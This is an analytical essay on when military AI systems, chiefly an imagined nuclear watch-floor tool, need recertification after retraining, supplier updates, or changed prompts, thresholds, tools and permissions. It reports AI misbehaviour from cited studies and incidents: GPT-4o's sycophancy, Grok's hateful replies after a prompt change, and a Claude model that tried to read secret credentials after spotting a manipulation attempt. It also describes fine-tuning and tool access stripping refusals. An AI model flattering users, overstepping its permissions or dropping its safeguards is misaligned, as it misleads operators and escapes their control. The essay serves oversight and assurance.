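There is little public data on how often armed forces retrain their fielded models. The most detailed plan is a worked example in *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024) for an imagined system that recognises vehicles for one US Army brigade. The brigade retrains the model before its yearly visit to a training centre, because the scenery there differs from its home base. It may retrain the model again during the visit or for another exercise. Once a year, contractors replace the model with an updated one, which they certify.

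A captain and a staff sergeant could retrain the model in the field in about 32 staff-hours each time. Collecting and labelling the new images would take another 120 hours, or 320 at the training centre. The yearly renewal and certification would take about 180 hours. These figures are illustrative estimates. Certifying every retrained version at 180 hours each would take more than five times as much work as the retraining itself, but certifying only once a year would leave the brigade using uncertified versions.

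In their earlier paper, Cruickshank and Kohtz advise retraining a ground-level vehicle detector at least every time the surroundings change, for instance from countryside to city, which could happen several times in one operation. They note that some models facing an active adversary need retraining every day. They class retraining as field-level maintenance, which units do themselves, and replacing a model as depot-level work.

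General Atomics uses field data to retrain a deployed model that labels objects at sea for an operator. The model takes input from aircraft sensors, and the system sends its detections and mistakes back to the developers. According to Chen and colleagues, automation can shorten the time from field report to new model from months or years to weeks or days. Since the system came into use, accuracy has risen by about 10.6 per cent and the amount of data by about 11 per cent. Despite this average gain, a retrained model could make new mistakes on a particular kind of ship.

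Fast retraining can also skip useful analysis. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, an article from the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre, Brower-Sinning warns that automatic systems just fit the old model to the new data. They do not examine why performance fell or whether the old and new data belong together, which risks a wider range of errors later. Her project aimed to automate some of the analysis that a data scientist would do before retraining.

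### Routine retraining as maintenance

There is a good case for treating routine retraining as maintenance. If the data come from the same source, the training procedure stays fixed and every new version must pass the same acceptance tests, the authority has already examined everything except the latest batch of data. Delay is also risky because the old model may be getting worse. In one of the Navy experiments, a classifier trained on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees correctly read all digits tilted by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those tilted by 90 to 120 degrees. If each review took three months, a model that needed retraining every quarter would always be one version behind.

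Retraining a model is only partly like replacing a worn part. A mechanic can measure the new part against a drawing, but two models trained the same way can match on everything the tests measure and still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

The watch-floor tool's image classifier may not satisfy the condition on data, even though its two infrared sensors stay the same from one quarterly retraining to the next. Missile launches are rare, so a quarter's new images will be mostly satellites, aircraft and debris. Unless the engineers keep the proportions fixed, missiles will make up a shrinking part of the training set. If the engineers train on labels that officers accepted on duty, the model will also be trained to treat any errors the officers overlooked as correct.

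A fixed training recipe should also limit the number of attempts. If engineers train 20 versions and submit the one with the best acceptance score, part of that score is luck.

The acceptance test is the weakest point. Suppose it contains 10,000 images, 100 of them of missiles. The old version of the classifier makes 300 errors, including 2 missed missiles, and the new version makes 246, including 8 missed missiles. Accuracy rises from 97.0 to 97.5 per cent even though the classifier misses four times as many missiles.

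A better test would set a separate limit for each label, include images with noise, cloud or unfamiliar backgrounds, and check that a score of 0.80 still means what it meant at certification. An analyst would look at every missile image that the old version labelled correctly and the new one did not. Part of the test should stay secret and change from time to time.

With those additions, the maintenance argument works for the classifier. It can only choose among four labels or show "unknown", so testers can examine each kind of mistake. The argument is much weaker for the language model, which can write almost anything. Its testers cannot list every behaviour that fine-tuning might disturb, and in the experiments on insecure code, fine-tuning damaged behaviours that few people would have thought to test.

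### Which events need a report and which a full review

The owner should report every new set of weights intended for operational use, even those the owner considers routine. The authority needs the full series to notice gradual drift from the version it certified. Experimental versions that never leave the laboratory need no report.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining of a classifier with the same data source, labelling method and recipe, and a pass on every acceptance limit | Report with test results before the new weights enter service |
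| The same retraining, with a failure on any limit | Keep the old version, or request a full review |
| Retraining on data from a new sensor, region or labelling method | Full review |
| A new model layout, length of training, or set of rewards and penalties | Full review |
| Fine-tuning of a language model, whatever the size of the dataset | Full review, with tests in the format of the training data |
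| Retraining to repair a known fault | Full review, with cases the developer has not seen |
| Replacement of weights by a system that learns in operation | Same treatment as any other retraining, with no automatic replacement |

A small dataset should not exempt a fine-tuned model from full review, because fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Owners are more likely to resist this rule than any other. A team that fine-tunes a model on 50 examples to correct its date format will find a full review excessive, and most such changes are probably harmless. But the team could usually correct the dates with a few lines of ordinary code, which are far easier to check.

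The rule in the last row would remove much of the speed that makes learning in operation attractive. That loss is acceptable in nuclear command and control, because otherwise the weights could change during a crisis, when nobody would have time to test them. A separate copy of the model can still learn from live data, and the owner can submit that copy for approval when it outperforms the one in service.

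## Updates to a foundation model made by its supplier

The owner of the watch-floor tool decides when to retrain its image classifier, but the supplier decides when the language model changes. The language model is a foundation model, a large general model that an outside company trains and sells to many customers. The tool sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back, so its owner never holds the weights. An upstream update is any change a supplier makes to a model or service that the certified system depends on.

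Suppliers may update a foundation model for ordinary commercial reasons, such as to cut running costs, repair a fault or please a much larger group of civilian customers. They may not know that a certificate exists.

### Four kinds of upstream update

| Kind | What the supplier does | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Announced new version | Offers new weights under a new name or date | A notice, often with test results |
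| Silent change | Puts different weights behind an unchanged product name | Nothing, unless the output looks odd |
| Change in serving | Runs the same weights at another precision, on other hardware or through different routing software, which decides which server handles a request | Nothing, and the version name is still correct |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering an old version | A deadline for moving to another one |

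An announced new version is the easiest change for a certifying authority to handle, because the customer can test it before switching. A change in how the supplier serves the model, such as its precision or hardware, is easy to miss because the supplier can truthfully say that the model is the same. It still changes the certified system, because the certified configuration includes precision and hardware. A supplier can also withdraw a certified version without the authority's agreement, so the owner should report a withdrawal when the supplier announces it, while there is still time to examine a replacement.

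### Different answers under one name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave each version 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The June version answered "not prime" almost every time, and giving that answer for every number would score 50 per cent.

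GPT-4's accuracy probably fell mainly because the June version stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, not because it had lost arithmetic ability. The March version followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. When the prompt left out the instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent. Over the same three months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the original test.

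Those models are long obsolete, but any system whose prompt depends on how one version behaves can fail in the same way. The watch-floor tool's system prompt might include an instruction to look up each track in the log before describing it. If a new version skipped the lookup, its drafts might read just as well as before.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without announcing the change in advance, and expected its effects to be subtle. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its consumer product, in less than a year.

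OpenAI's update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model's behaviour therefore changed three times in five days while its name stayed the same. If an authority had begun testing the new version on the Friday, that version would have been out of use by the middle of the next week.

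OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It now believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. On a watch floor, a sycophantic model might agree with an officer who typed that a track looked like a missile, when the officer needed an independent summary. A supplier's good test results are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a use the supplier never tested.

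### Version pinning

A customer can avoid most silent changes by pinning the version, which means setting its software to request one dated release instead of the product's general name. The supplier keeps that release available alongside newer ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI offered both in this form. With pinning, a new release reaches the watch-floor tool only when an engineer changes the date in the tool's settings, so the owner can see, test and report the change.

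Pinning usually fixes the weights but not the way the supplier runs them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three server faults that degraded the output of its Claude models in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted the output of three models, in one case for nine days. A hidden fault in a compiler affected a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

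Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September, but Anthropic did not post those dates until 9 September. None of the faults involved new weights, so a customer who had pinned a version would still have received faulty output. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three makers, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

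A customer can look for such faults by sending the same questions every day and comparing the answers. If a fault affects 16 per cent of requests, a daily set of 20 questions has a 97 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. If it affects 1 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the customer would need about 300 questions to reach 95 per cent. Even then, the faulty answer may look normal. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as admitting that its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

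Customers who use more of a supplier's software are exposed to more changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in its programming assistant in spring 2026. A change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour, but it cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The mistake got through human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Customers who connected to the model directly, without the assistant, were unaffected.

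Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. Old versions tie up hardware and staff, so few suppliers will keep one running for ever. A contract can require the supplier to give more notice of withdrawal than the authority needs for its examination. Holding a copy of the weights on the government's own servers is better, though expensive. The government can then check the hash, fix the precision and hardware, and keep the version as long as it likes. The extra cost is probably justified for a system that informs decisions about nuclear weapons.

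The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The agencies may do this through contract clauses or other means. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the final sanction is to end the contract. But that would take the model away from the people using it. A contract clause also does little against a compiler fault that the supplier has not noticed. A government-held copy of the model protects against both problems better than a contract clause does.

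### Improvements and old evidence

An owner who pins a model to its certified version also keeps that version's faults. For example, the certified version of a language model might sometimes open files it has no permission to use, while the supplier's next version does so far less often. Keeping the old version because it is certified would then make this misbehavior more likely than updating would.

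The new version still needs an examination, because the evidence behind the certificate is about the old one. The authority might have required certain barriers around the model based on the old tests, and nobody yet knows whether those barriers suit the new version's different faults.

A new version can also improve at some tasks while getting worse at the one a particular user needs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the June version of GPT-4 did better than the March version on questions that require combining several facts, but far worse on prime numbers. Suppose a new version gets more facts right than the old one but guesses more often when it lacks the answer. A student using the model for homework might prefer the new version, while an officer who needs the summary to say "origin unknown" when the origin is unknown might be better off with the old one.

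Whether a change makes a model better or worse is a poor guide to whether its certificate is still valid. A new version from a supplier needs at least as much review as a fine-tuned language model, because the customer usually knows less about how the supplier produced it.

### Effects on systems that nobody changed

Certified systems often pass their outputs to one another, and an update to one can then disturb the rest. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, illustrates this with an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers:

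- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious if System A's score is high.
- System C watches patients on the ward, and raises the alarm sooner for those whom System A classed as high risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, using System C's estimate of whether a patient will get worse.

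Each system has passed its own assessment. The supplier of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The change follows a plan declared in advance, so under EU law it would probably not require a new assessment of System A. But Systems B and C now receive scores that mean something different. They may be working outside the range of inputs on which their makers validated them, and System C could perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

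Suppose, for example, that System C treats any score of 10 per cent or more as high risk. The old System A gave an 82-year-old woman a score of 12 per cent, and the updated one gives her 8 per cent, which is closer to her true risk. System C now puts her in the low-risk group and calls a nurse only after a larger change in her pulse or blood pressure. Its makers chose that looser limit by studying patients whom the old System A had scored below 10 per cent, most of them younger than she is. System D may then plan to send her home earlier because System C has raised no alarm.

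An automatic check on System C's inputs would not detect the problem, because 8 per cent is a valid score. Someone would find it only by testing the four systems together or by comparing the scores System A gives the same patients before and after the update. The U.S. Air Force's rule on unchanged neighbouring components guards against the same problem in nuclear software.

On the watch floor, officers read the language model's drafts. Suppose they have learned that the old version writes "possible missile" only when the classifier's score is below 0.90. If a new version writes "possible" before every label, they can no longer tell a weak detection from a strong one, even though every sentence in the draft is accurate. Tests of the new version therefore need trained officers as well as graders who check the facts.

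### The 30-day rule

The US military wants new models much faster than such tests would normally allow. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026), told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The department will make this ability "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

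The strategy's main reason is that commercial models improve so quickly that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." It presents military AI as a race decided by speed, in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." It lists testing and certification among the blockers to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. The public text makes no exception for nuclear systems, but the strategy also has classified annexes.

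There is a good argument for adopting updates quickly. Keeping an old model means going without the new one's improvements, and in a task such as finding flaws in the military's own networks, an enemy with a newer model could exploit flaws the old one missed within days. The newer version can also be safer. But its value depends heavily on the task. If the watch-floor tool already writes clear and accurate summaries, a more capable model can improve them only slightly, while a new kind of error could mislead an officer during an alert.

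The strategy calls for the ability to deploy within 30 days, which does not necessarily mean that every program must switch by then. A program could have the new model running in its test laboratory by day 30 and keep the old one on the watch floor until the examination ends. That reading would also fit the June memorandum, which requires government approval of material modifications. But because the strategy also requires monthly reports on speed, an official under pressure to show fast deployment might treat day 30 as the deadline for switching.

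### What an examination can cover in 30 days

An authority that has its test cases, software and graders ready before the new version arrives could do a good deal of testing in a month. On the first day it could confirm which version it had received and run automated tests of format, refusals and tool use. In the following week it could run the old and new versions on archived watch logs and have graders read every summary on which they differed. It could then run both versions in parallel for two weeks, without showing the new version's drafts to the officers on duty.

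Rare errors take longer to detect. Five graders who each read for six hours a day, at five minutes a draft, can read 7,200 drafts in 20 working days. If they find no serious error, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 2,400, provided the test cases resemble real use. A tool that writes one summary an hour produces 8,760 a year, so it could still make three or four serious errors a year even if the graders found none. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require reading 30,000 drafts, which would take 83 working days.

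A month is also too short to retrain every shift of officers or to see how the model performs in another season, and it leaves little time to learn from other customers. The fault in GPT-4o was found within days because so many people were using it, but the compiler fault at Anthropic lasted almost two weeks. An authority that waits three months can read about such faults before it decides, although civilian customers will rarely use a model the way a watch floor does.

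Early access to a new model would give the certifying authority more time to examine it. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, describes an order of 2 June 2026 under which developers are asked to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners receive them. If the certifying authority were among the recipients, it could spend up to 60 days on the examination and still meet the target. The scheme is voluntary, however, and the authority would have to check that the released version matched the one it had received early.

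Thirty days is therefore a reasonable target for office tools, where a person can easily correct a bad draft. For the watch-floor tool, it is reasonable only as a deadline for starting the examination.

### Delays in practice

The department has taken much longer than 30 days to add models to its own AI portal, GenAI.mil. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would soon follow. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be ready in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but the portal's versions of ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the approval to months of security testing.

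Adding a supplier takes more work than updating a model that is already on the portal, so the delay doesn't prove that updates will miss the target. These models also handle only unclassified work. The approval they needed concerns the protection of sensitive data, so an approved model can still give wrong answers.

### Forced changes of supplier

Anthropic's Claude never joined the portal. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products from defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Anthropic was then the only AI company with a model deployed on the department's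 classified systems, where Claude mainly searched and summarised intelligence reports.

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude. Officials were to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with no workable alternative, and only with a plan to limit the risk. Public reports do not establish whether or how Claude was used in nuclear systems.

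The deadline for removing Claude moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, 49 days into the 180-day period ending on 29 September. Its research laboratory sent contractors a letter on 9 July telling them to finish by 1 September. Contractors who first learned of the requirement from that letter had 54 days to find every use of Claude, replace it and test the result.

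Finding every use of Claude may have been the hardest part, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends text to Claude. A certificate that lists only the application would also omit the foundation model. The record of the certified configuration should name every foundation model in the system, including those that subcontractors supply, and contracts should require each company in the chain to pass on notice of a change.

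The courts disagreed about the ban. A district judge ruled in August that the department's actions were illegal, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Anthropic's petitions in separate proceedings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court had earlier asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering the models or their updates to the department. A certifying authority needs every supplier to answer the same question, regardless of their relationship.

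A change of supplier replaces the weights and the serving hardware at the same time, and usually changes which system prompt wording works best. Little of the old evidence about the model's behaviour applies to its successor, and a deadline set for legal or political reasons doesn't reflect how long it takes to gather new evidence. The January strategy calls for modular designs that let another company's component be installed quickly, but the new model will still make different mistakes.

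The owner of the watch-floor tool can have the authority examine a second language model, from a different supplier, before anyone needs it. This roughly doubles the cost of examining the language model, and officers have to practise with both models. But if one supplier withdraws its model or the government bans it, the owner can switch to a configuration that the authority has already approved.

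## Changed prompts, settings, tools and permissions

An operator with the right password could change the watch-floor tool's behaviour in minutes, whereas retraining takes hours or days of work and an upstream update depends on a supplier. The operator could edit the system prompt, the classifier's 0.80 threshold or the language model's tools without changing the weights, so the hash of the weights would stay the same. The same is true of the reference documents, which software searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input, and the permissions, which determine what the model can do without a person's approval.

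### The Grok incident of July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, give the company's explanation.

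At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of its Grok bot and accidentally added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. They then experimented with the added text and blamed three instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the user's post, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, these instructions had led Grok to go along with any hatred already in a thread.

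xAI deleted the added instructions, simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies, and introduced more monitoring and more checks before release. It also promised to publish the new system prompt.

xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, and no other service that used a Grok model was affected. This is fairly good evidence that the text alone changed the behaviour, although it comes from xAI. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the company had also recently told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, so outsiders cannot be sure how much each instruction contributed.

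xAI already had a procedure for testing each new model, first alone and then with the bot's system prompt and tools. But the old instructions came in through a code update, and a hash of the approved prompt file might not have revealed them. A certificate should therefore cover the complete text that reaches the model, after every program has added its part.

The owner of the watch-floor tool can record everything it sends to the supplier, but not what the supplier adds. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets contract terms for federal purchases of language models. It lets agencies ask vendors about system-level prompts, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). But the memo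 encourages but does not require its use for national security systems, as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports, so the tool's owner would have to negotiate this disclosure itself.

In an earlier incident, in February 2025, a single xAI employee added an instruction to a prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed the instruction after users spotted it in the published prompt. The public can't read a classified tool's prompt, so a second person should approve every edit to it.

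### How much a small edit can matter

Even a change of punctuation can affect a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after the word "Answer". They tried ten equivalent formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest gap they found was 76 points.

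Those models are now old, and part of the effect may have come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity arose because rigid scoring rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as well established, but the largest study it cites, of 20 models, dates from 2024.

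Hua and colleagues' result is reassuring for a tool whose output people read, but less so if another program searches the drafts for the exact phrase "origin unknown". That program is as rigid as the scoring methods Hua and colleagues criticise.

Edits that change a prompt's meaning have larger effects. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated jobs in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then sent them requests designed to make them misuse their tools. Only the last paragraph of the system prompt changed between conditions. The figures show the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

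| Model | No added paragraph | "Check authorisation first" | "Use all available tools" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Much of the variation reflects how often the models used tools, rather than how well they chose. For example, DeepSeek did better when told to use more tools because it actually made fewer calls, which nobody could have predicted from reading the instruction.

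Testing can also miss such effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its programming assistant's system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, a broader set of tests found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after its release. The company now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt and checks the effect of each line by removing it.

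Anthropic had also lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Its tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter delays. But users noticed the difference, and the company reversed the change after about five weeks.

Reasoning settings can affect safety as well as quality. *SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer on tasks whose danger is clear only when information from several screens is combined. More reasoning reduced the rate of harmful actions in every model that offered both a lower and a higher setting, in one case from 91.6 to 47.3 per cent. An owner who turns reasoning down to save money could therefore unintentionally make a system less safe.

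### Moving a threshold

If the image classifier's owner lowers the threshold for the label "missile", the classifier will find more real missiles and mislabel more harmless objects. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) provides real figures for this trade-off, from tests of the face recognition algorithm that British police use to search photographs of people they have detained. The table below applies the algorithm's error rates to an imaginary test set of 10,000 tracks, with 1,000 missiles and 9,000 other objects.

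| Threshold | Missiles missed | Other objects labelled "missile" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 243 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1,179 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2,934 |

At these rates, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would find five more missiles and add 936 false alarms. The classifier's own numbers would differ, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would also change the officers' work. The tool is certified for up to 40 tracks an hour, or 960 a day, nearly all of which would be harmless. At that rate, the officers would see about 26 false "missile" labels a day with a threshold of 0.80 and about 126 with 0.75. They have learned to open the image behind every such label, but some would probably stop if they had five times as many to open. A threshold of 0.90 would remove the false alarms, but the tool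 would label about 8 per cent of missiles "unknown", and the officers are not trained to check that label.

Error totals can also hide differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the police algorithm wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 5.5 per cent of searches for black people. A missile classifier's false alarms might come mostly from one region or sensor, so a test of a new threshold should count errors separately for each region and sensor.

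Users may also press for a looser setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

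Another force, Suffolk Police, sets out in advance who may lower its threshold for live face recognition and when. The threshold is normally at least 0.55, but an authorised officer may consider a lower one if there is a good case for it, for example just after a terrorist attack, according to PoliticsHome. A certifying authority could similarly examine two thresholds and name the officer who may switch between them. But it should be wary of copying the emergency exception, because a false "missile" label could do the most harm in a nuclear crisis, whereas a false match in a manhunt wastes police time.

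### Added documents and tools

Giving a language model reference documents often makes its answers more accurate, but it can also weaken the model's refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The passages clearly increased the share of unsafe answers for most models. Llama-3-8B's share rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and it was still 7.9 per cent when the passages were safe.

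*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up test of five open models, found a less regular pattern. Every model did worst when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the topic without giving the answer, some models returned to their original rate of unsafe answers or a lower one, while others stayed above it. An owner therefore has to test a new set of documents with the model that will use it.

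The certificate should specify the source and format of the log of past tracks, and who may write to it. It should not specify the log's contents, because the log grows on every shift and the certificate would be out of date within the hour.

Tools can change a model's behaviour even before it uses them, because their descriptions are part of its input. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with instructions to use tools. Refusals were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with the tool instructions. A system prompt written for an agent (a model that acts through tools) made little difference by itself, but making tools available reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the models were asked to reply in words.

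*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small model refused 58 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot but 3 per cent as an agent. The format of the tool descriptions may be largely responsible, since rewriting the structured descriptions as plain text restored much of the difference between the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests.

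A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still act on it when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavior Beyond Text* that 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests that five open models refused in conversation led to unsafe tool calls when tools were available. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 runs in which a leading model refused in its reply but still attempted the forbidden action, even with the paragraph about authorisation in its prompt.

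A low rate of harm can also mislead. In *SEAM*, commercial models rarely carried out the harmful action, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

### From a wrong summary to a wrong action

A wrong summary does harm only if someone reads and believes it, and the watch-floor officer can first compare it with the track list, but a wrong action can do harm before anyone checks it. If the language model could send messages, it might report a possible missile to a higher headquarters, which could raise its alert level before the officer had opened the image. A correction would arrive after people had begun to act. Giving the model a new power to act therefore changes the kind of risk it poses, however well it writes.

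Removing an approval step can increase risk as much as adding a tool. Suppose the model proposes one message an hour, or 8,760 a year, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, which makes about nine a year. If the officers who approve messages catch 90 per cent of these, about one goes out. If the owner removes the approval step, all nine go out. The model's output is the same before and after this change, so a regression test that compared outputs would not detect it.

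Changes to access controls should also trigger recertification. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified a request as an attempt at manipulation, then tried to read four secret credentials anyway. In its written reasoning, it relied on the tools' access controls to determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt, but an operator who later relaxed them, thinking the change minor, would have removed the only barrier that worked. Across all six models, blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but did not measurably reduce the number of such calls the models attempted.

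### Whether prompts are part of what was certified

Engineers who want to edit prompts freely can make a reasonable argument:

1. The authority certified the model, and the model is its weights.
2. A system prompt is an input and changes no weights.
3. The authority tested the model on many inputs, so a new prompt is just one more.
4. Anyone can read a prompt and restore the old one in minutes, so mistakes are cheap.
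5. Prompt changes therefore need no approval.

A certificate must cover the behaviour of the whole system to be useful, because nobody on the watch floor uses the model's weights alone. A changed system prompt can therefore call for recertification even if the weights stay the same. The system prompt comes before every request, so a fault in it can affect every draft, while an officer's badly worded question affects only one. Tests normally use only the approved system prompt. Unless they used many different ones, thousands of test drafts may be weak evidence of how the system behaves under a new prompt.

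The fourth premise is only partly right. Restoring a prompt is quick once someone knows it is causing the problem, but xAI took 16 hours to switch Grok off and Anthropic took four days to remove one line. DeepSeek's results also show that reading a prompt is a poor way to predict its effects.

Each officer's question also changes the system's behaviour, but the authority need not approve every question, because the tests can include a sample of them and the certificate can describe the range that sample covers. Standing instructions do not vary from question to question, so the authority can examine their exact text.

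Civil aviation treats configuration as separate from code but still requires approval for it. AFuzion's *PDI's* quotes the software standard DO-178C, which defines a "parameter data item" as data that influence a program's behaviour without modifying its executable code. A paper by FAS, an aviation software forum, explains that the standard requires developers to show that a parameter data file is correct and complete, and to verify it. The U.S. Air Force goes further and counts configuration files as software. A prompt can similarly have its own file, owner and procedure and still be part of what the authority certified.

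### Log entry, regression test or review

The response should depend on what the change could do.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new date in a field that the tests covered | Log entry |
| A switch between thresholds that the authority has examined | Log entry |
| A corrected typing error in the system prompt | Regression test |
| A reworded description of an existing tool | Regression test that includes tool calls |
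| A one-line instruction on tone or length | Short review |
| A new threshold or a lower reasoning effort | Review |
| A new read-only database | Review |
| A new ability to send messages, or to act without approval | Full review, as for a new system |

A log entry should record who made the change, who approved it, and the complete old and new text or setting. Adding the current date to a prompt for the first time is an ordinary edit and needs a regression test. Testers can also run archived tracks under dates several years ahead and check that nothing in the drafts changes except the date. After that, each new day needs only an automatic log entry.

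Correcting a typing error in a prompt is usually harmless, but it can reverse an instruction, as when "now" is corrected to "not". An automated comparison on a few hundred archived tracks takes only minutes, so there is little reason to skip it. It should compare the changed version with both the certified version and the latest one.

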